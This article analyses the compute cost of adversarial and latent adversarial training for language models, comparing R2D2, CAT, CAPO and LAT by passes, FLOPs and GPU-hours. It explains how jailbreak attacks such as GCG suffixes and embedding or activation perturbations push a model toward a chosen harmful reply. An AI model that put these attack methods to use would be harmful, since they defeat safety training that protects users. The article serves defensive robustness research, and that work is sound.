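# The compute cost of adversarial and latent adversarial training for language models

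## What adversarial training is and how its cost is measured

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to trick. During training, a search procedure alters the model's inputs, or the numbers the model computes internally, until the model fails. Training then adjusts the model to behave well despite the alteration. For language models, the failure is usually a harmful answer to a prompt worded to get past the model's safety training. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the search alters the internal numbers instead of the prompt.

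The search takes computation that ordinary training does not need, and the finished model sometimes does worse at ordinary work. Researchers call such drawbacks an alignment tax. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates lost performance from development costs (researchers' time, compute, pay for human feedback) and from delay before release. Adversarial training can involve all three. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch to a rival model without it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (OpenAI, 2023) also warns that any alignment tax may hold back the adoption of alignment methods, since developers are under pressure to deploy their most capable model.

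*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines lost performance as the model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Concern about this loss predates chatbots. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces it to the adversarial training of image classifiers, which became more robust but less accurate.

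### Language models, training and jailbreaks

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. The model's weights, or parameters, determine how each layer transforms these numbers, and the intermediate values are called activations. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Most of the models in this literature have between one and eight billion parameters.

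A forward pass is one run of the model from tokens to probabilities. In training, the computer compares the prediction with the desired text and calculates a loss, a single number that grows as the prediction gets worse. A backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers to calculate a gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Training moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process. A backward pass can also calculate the gradient for the embeddings or for the activations at some layer, which makes many attacks possible.

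Pretraining is this procedure applied to a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning continues it on a much smaller, chosen dataset. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) uses a version in which a "toward" term raises the probability of a refusal and an "away" term lowers the probability of a harmful reply. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful reply anyway, for instance by wrapping the request in role-play, computer code or another language.

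Many of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. LoRA saves a good deal of memory but less computation than one might expect, because the gradient still has to pass back through the frozen network to reach the adapters (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*).

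### An inner search and an outer update

The standard statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image classifiers. In slightly modernised notation it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

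The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The input *x* and its correct answer *y* come from the dataset *D*. The perturbation *δ* comes from *S*, the set of perturbations that the attack may use, typically all those below some size. The model with weights *θ* is *f*, and *L* is the loss. The "max" term is the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause on one example. *E* averages this loss over the data, and "min" means choosing the weights that make the average as low as possible.

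Adversarial training combines an inner search for the worst perturbation *δ* with an outer update of the weights, and the inner search usually accounts for most of the extra compute. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that finding the true worst case is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it. Practitioners approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a small random perturbation, runs the model forward and backward to get the gradient with respect to *δ*, and moves *δ* a short step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the permitted set, PGD moves *δ* back to the edge. It then repeats the process, so *K* steps require *K* forward and *K* backward passes before each weight update.

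The size of *K* therefore matters for cost as well as safety. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were close together. This suggests that a short search finds perturbations about as bad as any gradient method will find. However, the experiment used small images and could not exclude rare, much worse perturbations.

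For chat models, the inner search usually looks for a perturbation that makes a particular harmful reply likely, so it lowers the loss on that reply instead of raising the loss on the right answer. The outer update then trains the model to refuse under the same perturbation. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe existing LAT methods in this two-level form and argue that a fixed target exposes the model to too narrow a range of bad behaviour. Training sets normally include harmless conversations too, because a model can otherwise reach a low loss by refusing everything, and training on them adds forward and backward passes.

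### Why text is harder to attack than numbers

PGD changes its input in small steps, which works for pixel values but not for tokens, because tokens are discrete. The gradient gives a direction in embedding space, but a step in that direction almost always ends at a point that matches no token. The nearest token may be too far away for the gradient to predict the loss there. The attack therefore has to test actual substitutions, and each test requires another forward pass.

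There are far too many possible substitutions to try them all. A sentence of *m* words with *n* alternatives for each has (*n*+1)<sup>*m*</sup> versions, according to *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022). Ten words with four alternatives each give nearly ten million versions. An attack that can append any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10<sup>90</sup> options. Discrete attacks such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which improves a string of added tokens, therefore use gradients only to shortlist candidates, then test many of them. R2D2, a 2024 method, runs GCG throughout training.

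Perturbing the embeddings takes less compute than perturbing the text, and PGD works on them directly. Researchers first did this with BERT-type models, which classify text, mostly to improve accuracy. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) ran several PGD steps on the word embeddings and used the weight gradients from every step, which the attack's own backward passes produce with almost no extra compute. BERT's average score on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 78.3 to 79.4. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) trained the model to give nearly the same output when its embeddings moved slightly, using one attack step per update, and also reported gains.

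Altinisik and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT on film reviews took 79 minutes without attacks, about 160 with embedding attacks and about 1,500 or more with word substitutions. When attacks swapped words in those reviews, the models trained on embedding attacks did no better than plain BERT, but the models trained on word substitutions did. Zhu and colleagues had called embedding attacks strictly stronger than text attacks because they can reach points that no text can. This is true only if the size limit on *δ* leaves room to reach other tokens' embeddings, and a tight limit does not. Whether the faster numerical attacks prepare a model for real text attacks therefore has to be tested, and the results have been better for chat models than for BERT.

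### Units of cost

Papers report cost in several units, and the choice can change a comparison by more than a factor of ten.

The simplest measure is the number of passes. Counting passes needs no special equipment, but it treats a forward pass and a backward pass as equal and ignores the length of the text. It also ignores that a graphics processor (GPU) can run many short forward passes in parallel. Sheshadri and colleagues found that one method used over 700 times as many passes as another, but about 36 times as many GPU-hours.

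FLOPs, or floating-point operations, measure the amount of arithmetic. He and colleagues use a common approximation for a model with *N* parameters that processes *D* tokens. A forward pass takes 2*ND* FLOPs, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. A forward and backward pass that computes gradients for all the weights takes 6*ND*. An attack step needs the gradient only for the perturbation, so it takes about 4*ND*, or less if the perturbation is applied at a middle layer, because the backward pass can stop there.

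Wall-clock time is how long the researcher waits for a run to finish. GPU-hours are that time multiplied by the number of GPUs, so eight GPUs running for three hours make 24 GPU-hours. Both measures depend on the hardware and on how efficient the code is, and a recent chip does much more in an hour than one from 2017. Peak memory determines which GPUs can run the job. The monetary cost, which few papers state, is GPU-hours times the rental price, plus fees for any outside model that helps write attacks.

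### What the cost is compared with

Overhead is computation beyond a baseline, usually the same fine-tuning without attacks. The other common baseline is pretraining, and the choice can change the figure greatly. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a seven-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, with one forward and one backward pass per example. Adversarial training on the same examples adds eight attack steps before each update, each with one forward and one backward pass. If the model was pretrained on a trillion tokens in sequences of the same length, the added computation is about 800% of ordinary fine-tuning but only about 0.004% of pretraining.

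| | Passes | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20,000 | 2.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Adversarial training | 180,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Pretraining | 4,000,000,000 | 4.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

Adversarial training takes nine times as many passes as the fine-tuning and about six times as many FLOPs, because an attack step takes less compute than a weight update. The same run takes less than 1/20,000 of the compute used for pretraining, so whether its compute is large or negligible depends on the baseline.

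Adversarial training's compute is negligible next to pretraining's only while the adversarial dataset is small. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, using roughly 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours per model, and then fine-tuned them on about 4 billion tokens, or about 0.7% as many. If each fine-tuning example took nine times as much compute, fine-tuning would take more than 6% as much compute as pretraining, which a developer would notice. Someone who starts from a freely downloadable model does no pretraining, so only the comparison with fine-tuning means much to them.

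Some headline figures use neither baseline. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports a 299-fold saving for its embedding-attack method, CAT, compared with R2D2. This figure does not measure how much compute CAT adds to ordinary fine-tuning.

### Benchmarks for capability and robustness

Five test sets recur in the experiments:

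- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) asks multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to physics.
- ARC asks multiple-choice school science questions, in an easy and a challenge set.
- MT-Bench poses open-ended requests in conversation, and another language model grades the replies.
- XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and so catches models that refuse too much.
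- HarmBench supplies harmful requests, a range of attacks, and a classifier that judges whether the model complied.

Xhonneux and colleagues warn that researchers usually run MMLU and ARC without chat formatting, so a model that refuses most requests in conversation can still score well.

Papers usually report robustness as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked prompts on which the model gives the unwanted output. A stricter measure, the at-least-one ASR, is the share of harmful prompts on which any attack in a set succeeds. It is never lower than the ASR of the best single attack in the set, and it can be high even when each attack's own ASR is low, because different attacks can succeed on different prompts.

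## Cost calculated from the training algorithms

Adversarial training repeats the same few operations thousands of times, so most of its compute can be calculated from the algorithm. Each method attacks an example in a set number of steps, each with a known number of forward and backward passes through the model, and the weight update adds a few more. Attacking one example takes 2,570 passes with R2D2, which searches for text, and 20 with CAT, which perturbs embeddings.

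### GCG: one gradient, hundreds of tests

GCG adds a short string of tokens to a harmful request and improves the string until the model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen harmful reply. Call the prompt with its added string *x* and the chosen reply *t*. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to *t*:

$$L_{\text{GCG}} = -\log f_\theta(t \mid x)$$

The loss falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1. GCG lowers it by repeating four operations:

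1. Run the model forward on the prompt, the added string and the reply, then backward to get the gradient at each token of the string.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if some other token stood at each position, and shortlist the most promising tokens for each.
3. Pick some of these substitutions at random, make each one in its own copy of the prompt, and run the model forward on every copy.
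4. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again from there.

He and colleagues attack text classifiers this way, but a classifier gives no reply, so they raise the loss on the correct label instead. They add 10 tokens and shortlist 256 replacements for each, giving 2,560 possible substitutions. They test 128 of these per iteration, compared with GCG's default of 512.

The third operation uses nearly all the compute. At the default setting, one iteration takes one backward pass and 513 forward passes, and changes only one token. A finished attack therefore needs a long search, which Xhonneux and colleagues estimate takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. At 513 per iteration, 200,000 evaluations would be about 390 iterations.

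### R2D2: a pool of saved attacks

Running a search of that length before every weight update would be too slow, so R2D2 saves its attacks and keeps improving them. Its pool holds 180 cases, each with a prompt, an added string, and the harmful reply the string should produce. Before each update, R2D2 draws eight cases at random and runs five GCG iterations on each, starting from the saved string. The model changes little between updates, so a string that nearly worked before is usually a good starting point. Every 50 updates, R2D2 restarts a fifth of the cases with new strings, which keeps the attacks varied.

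In a run of 500 updates, each place in the pool is selected about 22 times and gets about 110 GCG iterations in total. These are divided among the strings that occupy that place in turn, so each string gets far fewer iterations than a full search would use.

After the attack, R2D2 updates the weights to lower the sum of three losses:

$$L = \underbrace{-\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\big)}_{\text{away}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; L_{\text{utility}}$$

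The away and toward losses are the two terms of refusal training, which here uses one fixed refusal. The utility loss is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations. Because the refusal and the harmful reply are different texts, each attacked example needs two forward and two backward passes in the update, while each harmless example needs one of each.

Xhonneux and colleagues calculate the cost of the attack as follows:

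$$5 \times (512 + 1) = 2{,}565 \text{ forward passes}, \qquad 5 \text{ backward passes}$$

The 512 forward passes test candidate substitutions, and the extra one evidently accompanies the gradient computation. R2D2's published settings support this figure, since they specify five iterations per case and GCG runs 512 tests by default. The figure covers improving one saved attack once, so a case that comes up 22 times requires that compute 22 times.

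The rest of the calculation uses settings that differ from the published ones. Xhonneux and colleagues assume, based on notes in the released code, that R2D2 attacks 32 examples before each of 2,000 updates. The published description gives 8 examples per update and 500 updates, which would mean one-sixteenth as many attack passes over the whole run.

### CAT and CAPO: ten steps on the embeddings

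CAT, the embedding-attack method of Xhonneux and colleagues, keeps the toward, away and utility losses and replaces the search. Every token of the harmful prompt gets its own small perturbation, a list of numbers that the attack adds to the token's embedding. PGD adjusts all of them at once to make a particular harmful reply *ŷ* more likely:

$$\delta^{(s+1)} = \delta^{(s)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta^{(s)})\big)$$

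Here *s* counts the steps and *α* is the step size. The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative, so every number in *δ* moves by the same amount. The perturbations can be no larger than a set fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings.

CAT uses ten steps, or 20 passes, while R2D2 uses 2,570 passes, 128.5 times as many. CAT uses fewer only because it leaves out the tests, which a numerical perturbation does not need.

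CAT uses the same perturbation in the toward and away losses. Xhonneux and colleagues considered a separate attack for the toward loss that would make the refusal less likely, but left it for later work, partly because of the extra computation. With ten steps for each attack, the number of passes would double to 40.

CAT also changes the away loss. In CAT's experiments, R2D2's version did not produce a model that was both robust and reasonably useful, so the method minimises the log-probability of the harmful reply directly. This log-probability can fall without limit, and in early experiments it came to dominate training until models stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore sets thresholds beyond which further reductions in the toward and away losses count for almost nothing. These changes do not affect the number of passes.

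CAPO, a variant from the same paper, drops the utility data. It adapts identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one reply to another by a set margin. Let *θ*<sub>0</sub> stand for the weights before training, *y* for the refusal and *ŷ* for the harmful reply. CAPO calculates

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}$$

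and minimises (*h* − 1/(2*β*))<sup>2</sup>. The first term measures how much more likely the refusal has become since training began, and the second does the same for the harmful reply. With *β* at 0.25, the setting for the main runs, the target for *h* is 2. The odds of a refusal over the harmful reply, with the attack in place, should then be about 7.4 times what the original model gave without an attack. Because the loss penalises overshooting as well as falling short, the model has less reason to drift into refusing everything.

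CAPO also needs the original model's probabilities for both replies, which takes two more forward passes per example. Xhonneux and colleagues leave these passes out of their count. The omission hardly matters, because the original model receives the prompt without the perturbation, so its probabilities never change and a developer can calculate them once and store them.

Some attack during training seems necessary, though a single step improved robustness about as much as ten. Without an attack, CAPO's loss lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma-2B by only 2.5 percentage points. With the ten-step attack, the rate fell from 70% to 17.5%.

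### Harmless examples dilute the overhead

The algorithms attack only the harmful examples, so the overhead of an update depends on how many of them are in the batch, the set of examples processed before each update. A CAT batch has 8 harmful examples out of 64, while all 64 examples in a CAPO batch are harmful. The table gives the number of passes for one update, using Xhonneux and colleagues' assumptions about R2D2's batch.

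| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Harmless examples | 224 | 56 | 0 |
| Passes for the attack | 82,240 | 160 | 1,280 |
| Passes for the losses | 576 | 144 | 256 |
| Total, relative to the losses alone | 144 times | 2.1 times | 6 times |

Xhonneux and colleagues write that ten attack steps increase training time by an order of magnitude. By their own counting rules, the increase is sixfold for CAPO and about twofold for CAT, which attacks one example in eight. Mixing in more harmless data lowers the relative overhead further but does not reduce the total compute the attack uses.

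R2D2's overhead stays large even though seven-eighths of the examples in its batch are harmless. With the published setting of 8 attacked examples per update, the attack would still take 20,560 passes.

### LAT: perturbing the activations

LAT treats the model as two parts joined at some layer. The lower part *f* turns the text into activations, and the upper part *g* turns the activations into an output. The attack adds its perturbation at the join. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an untargeted version, in which the attack makes the right answer *y* as unlikely as it can:

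$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta_i} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{with } \|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon$$

The condition on the right limits the size of the perturbation to *ε*. The method also keeps every perturbed activation between the lowest and highest values in the unperturbed batch, so that the attack does not produce states the model would never reach.

This attack needs no example of bad behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted version, which steers the model towards a specific harmful reply. For a prompt with a harmful reply *r* and a harmless reply *c*, the attack minimises

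$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(c \mid \delta)\big)$$

The weight update then minimises the same expression with *r* and *c* exchanged, plus a loss on harmless conversations.

The two terms of the attack loss involve different replies, so each attack step runs the model forward and backward on two texts, whereas CAT's attack uses only the harmful one. For the same number of steps, the attack in this version of LAT takes about twice as much computation, although a GPU with enough memory can process both texts together.

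Sheshadri and colleagues also perturb several layers at once. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, they attack layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own size limit, and change only the prompt positions. A single backward pass produces the gradients for all four perturbations, so they do not take four times as many passes as one.

That backward pass can stop at the lowest attacked layer, because nothing below it depends on a perturbation. This is LAT's one built-in saving over embedding attacks, and its size depends on where the attack is. He and colleagues write the share of layers that the backward pass covers as

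$$\rho = \frac{L_{\text{all}} - l_a - 1}{L_{\text{all}}}$$

where *L*<sub>all</sub> is the number of layers and *l*<sub>a</sub> is the attacked layer. An attack on layer 8 of 32 gives a *ρ* of 0.72, so the backward pass does 28% less work. Sheshadri and colleagues' strongest version attacks the embeddings too, and its backward pass has to go all the way down.

The best layers to attack tend to be low ones, where attacks save the least compute. Casper and colleagues tried various layers and chose relatively early ones for language models, such as layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier, where *ρ* is 0.83. In their image classifier, they attacked the activations after the last main block, so an attack step there could skip almost the whole network. He and colleagues got their best LAT results at layer 4 or 8, depending on the model.

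### From passes to floating-point operations

A pass that stops early or skips the weights' gradients takes less arithmetic than a full pass, but this difference doesn't show up in a count of passes. The FLOP rules from He and colleagues account for it. For a model with *N* parameters and a text of *T* tokens, a forward pass takes 2*NT* FLOPs, a backward pass that computes only the perturbation's gradient takes another 2*NT*, and a full training pass, forward and backward, takes 6*NT*.

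The backward pass computes up to two gradients at each layer. The first is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activations, which takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass and is the only one an attack needs. The second is the gradient with respect to the layer's weights, which is computed from the first and takes about as much again.

Under these rules, one PGD step on the embeddings takes 4*NT*, so CAT's ten steps take 40*NT*. R2D2's five GCG iterations take 5 × (2 × 513 + 2)*NT*, or 5,140*NT*. The ratio of R2D2's compute to CAT's is still 128.5, because a forward pass and a backward pass for an input gradient count the same.

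**CAT.** With *k* attack steps, the search takes 4*kNT*. The update then runs the model forward on a clean copy of the example and on an attacked copy, for 4*NT*. CAT trains only LoRA adapters, so the two backward passes skip the frozen network's weight gradients and take another 4*NT*. The adapters' own gradients are negligible, since the adapters contain less than 1% as many parameters as the model. The total is

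$$C_{\text{CAT}} \approx 4kNT + 8NT = (4k + 8)NT$$

**LAT.** Each attack step takes a forward pass of 2*NT* and a shortened backward pass of 2*ρNT*. The update needs a clean and an attacked forward pass, and He and colleagues' code runs one more to find out the dimensions of the activations it is going to perturb. That makes *k* + 3 forward passes. They train all the weights in this case, so the two backward passes of the update take 4*NT* each:

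$$C_{\text{LAT}} = 2(k+3)NT + 2k\rho NT + 8NT$$

### A worked example

He and colleagues apply these formulas to Llama-3.1-8B, with texts of 512 tokens. They use the model as a two-way classifier and count 7.50 billion parameters, presumably because the classifier does without the large final layer that scores every token in the vocabulary. *NT* is then 3.84 × 10<sup>12</sup>. With eight attack steps, and LAT attacking layer 4 of 32, *ρ* is 0.84 and the costs in multiples of *NT* are:

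| | CAT | LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes in the attack | 16 | 16 |
| Backward passes in the attack | 16 | 13.5 |
| Extra forward pass for dimensions | 0 | 2 |
| Forward passes in the update | 4 | 4 |
| Backward passes in the update | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 43.5 |
| Share spent on the attack | 80% | 68% |

Plain fine-tuning of all the weights takes 6*NT* FLOPs per example, so CAT takes 6.7 times as much computation and LAT 7.3 times as much. An example takes about 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPs with plain fine-tuning, 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> with CAT and 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> with LAT.

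The baseline may slightly overstate or understate CAT's relative compute, depending on how a developer would otherwise train the model. Plain fine-tuning with LoRA takes about 4*NT*, and CAT takes ten times that. All these multiples are also for training that attacks every example, as it does for these classifiers. A chat model's batch is mostly harmless conversations, which lowers the multiple.

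He and colleagues report a CAT total of 184.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOPs per example, well above the 153.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> that 40*NT* gives. The totals differ because their CAT runs used ten attack steps, while their LAT runs used eight. With *k* = 10, the formula gives 48*NT*, or about 184 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Using ten steps also accounts for the CAT totals of the two smaller models they tested. Their LAT total of 167.0 × 10<sup>12</sup> matches the formula at eight steps.

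CAT therefore appears to use about 10% more compute than LAT in the printed totals. But with ten steps each, the formulas give a slightly lower total for CAT, 48*NT* against 50.9*NT* for LAT. In this setup, LAT uses less compute than CAT only from 20 steps on.

Even that comparison is weak evidence about whether attacking embeddings or activations takes less compute, because the LAT runs updated all the weights and the CAT runs updated only adapters. If LAT also used adapters and skipped the extra forward pass, it would take 37.5*NT* at eight steps, against 40*NT* for CAT. This difference of about 6% comes from stopping the backward pass at layer 4.

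A developer could save the same amount of compute again by storing the activations below the attacked layer, which do not change during the attack, instead of recalculating them at every step. The number of steps affects total compute far more than either saving does. Each step takes close to 4*NT*, two-thirds of the compute for a plain fine-tuning example, so most attempts to reduce the compute these methods need shorten the attack or run it on a smaller model.

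The formulas also show how much R2D2's compute depends on reusing attacks. In the variant that He and colleagues run, each round attacks 200 examples with GCG, adds the successful attacks to a pool, and then trains for 200 updates on a mixture of pooled attacks and clean text. A GCG iteration with 128 tests takes 260*NT*, but each attack can serve in several updates, so He and colleagues divide the search's compute among all the training examples. This gives 3,750 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOPs per example for Llama-3.1-8B, about 22 times LAT's figure. The search still accounts for more than 97% of the total.

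### What the counts leave out

A ratio of passes is a poor guide to running time because some passes can run in parallel. The 512 tests in a GCG iteration are independent, so enough GPUs could run them all at once, whereas each PGD step starts from the result of the last. With unlimited hardware, which no developer has, R2D2's five iterations would take about as long as 15 sequential passes (a forward pass, a backward pass and a round of tests in each iteration), and CAT's ten steps would take about as long as 20. R2D2 would finish first despite doing more than a hundred times as much arithmetic.

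The comparisons above assume the same number of tokens in every pass. Harmful requests are often a sentence or two, and harmless conversations can be much longer, so the attack's share of the FLOPs may be smaller than its share of the passes. A GCG implementation can also save computation by storing and reusing the intermediate results for the text before the added string, which is the same in every test copy. The FLOP rules also leave out attention, the step that combines information from each token with information from earlier ones. For a model like Llama-3.1-8B, attention adds about 1% at 512 tokens, and this percentage grows in proportion to the length of the text.

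**Memory.** A GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory on every pass, about 15 gigabytes for 7.5 billion parameters at two bytes each. If the batch is small, the processor may spend much of its time waiting for the weights. The GPU also has to store activations from the forward pass for use in the backward pass, which limits how many examples fit on it at once. Xhonneux and colleagues compress the weights to four bits each during training, which saves memory but doesn't change the FLOP count under the rules of He and colleagues.

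Every GPU operation takes some time to launch, whatever its size, and the processor sometimes has to wait for other work to finish. On Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, a variant of LAT that needs less compute cut the estimated FLOPs by 41% but the measured time by only 12.7%. He et al. attribute the smaller time saving to these launch and waiting times. They also measured CAT as slower than LAT when both used eight attack steps, the reverse of what the formulas predict.

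These figures are all for one example or one update, but the methods need different numbers of updates. A method that halves the compute per update saves nothing overall if it needs twice as many updates. Xhonneux and colleagues trained most of their CAT models for five passes through the data and their CAPO models for 20.

**Preparation and tuning.** Targeted attacks need pairs of harmful and harmless replies. Sheshadri and colleagues used three language models to write their requests, harmful replies and refusals. This one-off step takes modest compute, since writing a reply requires roughly as much arithmetic as one forward pass over the finished text. Tuning can take far more. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for a suitable perturbation size in every experiment, and found that results also depended on the dataset and the choice of layers. A study by He and colleagues also reports the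 best combination of layer and perturbation size from a series of LAT runs. A developer who tries ten settings needs ten training runs, and formulas for the compute used per step don't count the nine extra runs.

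## Cost measured in training experiments

Across four papers, R2D2 used from about 4 to more than 700 times as much compute as training with numerical attacks. The researchers measured different things and disagree about how much computation an R2D2 run involves. R2D2 defends very well against GCG, but runs that use much less compute often do better against other attacks.

### The original R2D2 run

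Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced R2D2 in *HarmBench*. They used it to train Mistral 7B for 500 updates, which took 16 hours on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours.

The run took so few GPU-hours because it reused saved attacks. A full GCG search against a model of this size takes 20 minutes on one A100. Running a new search for each of eight examples before each of the 500 updates would have taken 1,333 GPU-hours, about ten times as many as the whole run took.

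GCG succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against the 13-billion-parameter version. R2D2 also lowered the success rate of every other attack in the benchmark, compared with Zephyr-7B, a chat model built from Mistral 7B without adversarial training. The improvement was smaller for attacks that do not resemble GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request.

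### Passes and seconds per update

Xhonneux and colleagues counted the passes in full training runs of R2D2, CAT and CAPO. They also timed one update of each method with Mistral 7B on a single A100.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Examples per update | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Passes per update | 82,816 | 300 | 1,536 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
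| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

R2D2's run takes 708 times as many passes as CAT's and 299 times as many as CAPO's. The paper's headline figure of 299 is therefore for CAPO. CAPO has fewer updates than CAT but attacks every example in the batch, so its run takes more than twice as many passes. The calculation of CAT's total uses 54 harmless examples per batch, but the batch has 56. Correcting this lowers the ratio of R2D2's passes to CAT's from 708 to 699.

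Attacking one example takes 128.5 times as many passes with R2D2 as with CAT. The ratio for the whole run is higher because, in this count, R2D2 attacks 32 examples per update, compared with 8 for CAT, and runs 2.6 times as many updates. With the published settings (8 attacked examples per update, 500 updates) and the same harmless data, R2D2's total would fall to about 10.5 million passes. That is 45 times CAT's total and 19 times CAPO's.

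An R2D2 update took 490 times as long as a CAT update but used only 276 times as many passes. One would expect the time ratio to be the smaller of the two, because a GPU can run GCG's tests in parallel but has to run PGD's steps in sequence. A CAPO update took the same time as a CAT update, despite using five times as many passes. CAPO's limit on text length is half of CAT's, but that could explain only part of the discrepancy.

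### Two figures for one method

At 1,567.8 seconds per update, 2,000 updates would take 871 hours on one A100, or more than 36 days. This is 6.8 times the 128 GPU-hours that Mazeika and colleagues reported.

Most of the gap comes from the number of updates. The original run had 500, which would take 218 GPU-hours at 1,567.8 GPU-seconds each. The remaining factor of 1.7 comes from the compute per update, which in the original run was 115 seconds on eight GPUs, or 922 GPU-seconds.

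Batch handling may explain some of that. One A100 is unlikely to hold 256 examples at once while training a model of this size, so it has to process them in small groups and add up the gradients. Small groups tend to leave part of the GPU idle.

The cost also depends on the number of attacked examples, which is hard to establish. As a rough check, if a full 20-minute search has 500 iterations, a common setting, then each GCG iteration takes 2.4 seconds on an A100. The table applies this speed to three interpretations of R2D2's settings.

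| Examples attacked per update | Updates | GCG iterations in the run | GPU-hours for the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in total | 500 | 20,000 | 13 |
| 8 on each of eight GPUs | 500 | 160,000 | 107 |
| 32 in total | 2,000 | 320,000 | 213 |

The published description, read literally, matches the first row. In that case, the attacks would take only a tenth of the reported 128 GPU-hours, and each weight update would take more than 100 seconds on eight GPUs, which is implausibly slow for ordinary fine-tuning. If each GPU instead attacked eight examples of its own, the attacks would take 107 GPU-hours, leaving a much more believable 21 for the weight updates. R2D2 would then take about 350 times as many passes as CAT, instead of 45 or 708. This is an inference from the timings, which a slow implementation could also explain.

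The last row shows the settings that Xhonneux and colleagues assumed. At 2.4 seconds per iteration, the attacks would take 213 GPU-hours, about a quarter of what their timing implies. Their R2D2 code therefore probably ran GCG much more slowly than its developers did.

### LAT: 729 times fewer passes, 36 times fewer GPU-hours

Sheshadri and colleagues ran R2D2 themselves on Llama 2 7B Chat and compared it with refusal training alone, refusal training with embedding attacks, and refusal training with both embedding and latent attacks. Of the four comparisons, only theirs has a baseline that involves no attacks.

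In a count that follows Xhonneux and colleagues' rules, each of the two numerical methods took 9 times as many passes as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. R2D2's attack accounts for only part of that difference, because a harmful example takes 2,574 passes with R2D2 and 4 with refusal training, a ratio of 644. With a similar mix of harmful and harmless data, R2D2 must also have processed at least ten times as many examples as refusal training.

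R2D2 took 729 times as many passes as LAT but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. R2D2 ran on eight GPUs and LAT on one, so R2D2 took roughly 4.5 times as long to train. Every training run finished in under 12 hours, so R2D2 used less than 96 GPU-hours and LAT less than 2.7.

The two ratios differ by a factor of 20 because the count ignores parallel processing, which speeds up GCG's tests far more than PGD's successive steps. Faster hardware may also have helped LAT, since the single GPU was an A100 in some experiments and a newer H100 in others.

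In these experiments, R2D2 completed about 20 times as many passes per GPU-hour as LAT. In Xhonneux and colleagues' timings, R2D2 completed about half as many passes per second as CAT. This contrast is another reason to doubt that 1,567.8 seconds is typical of R2D2.

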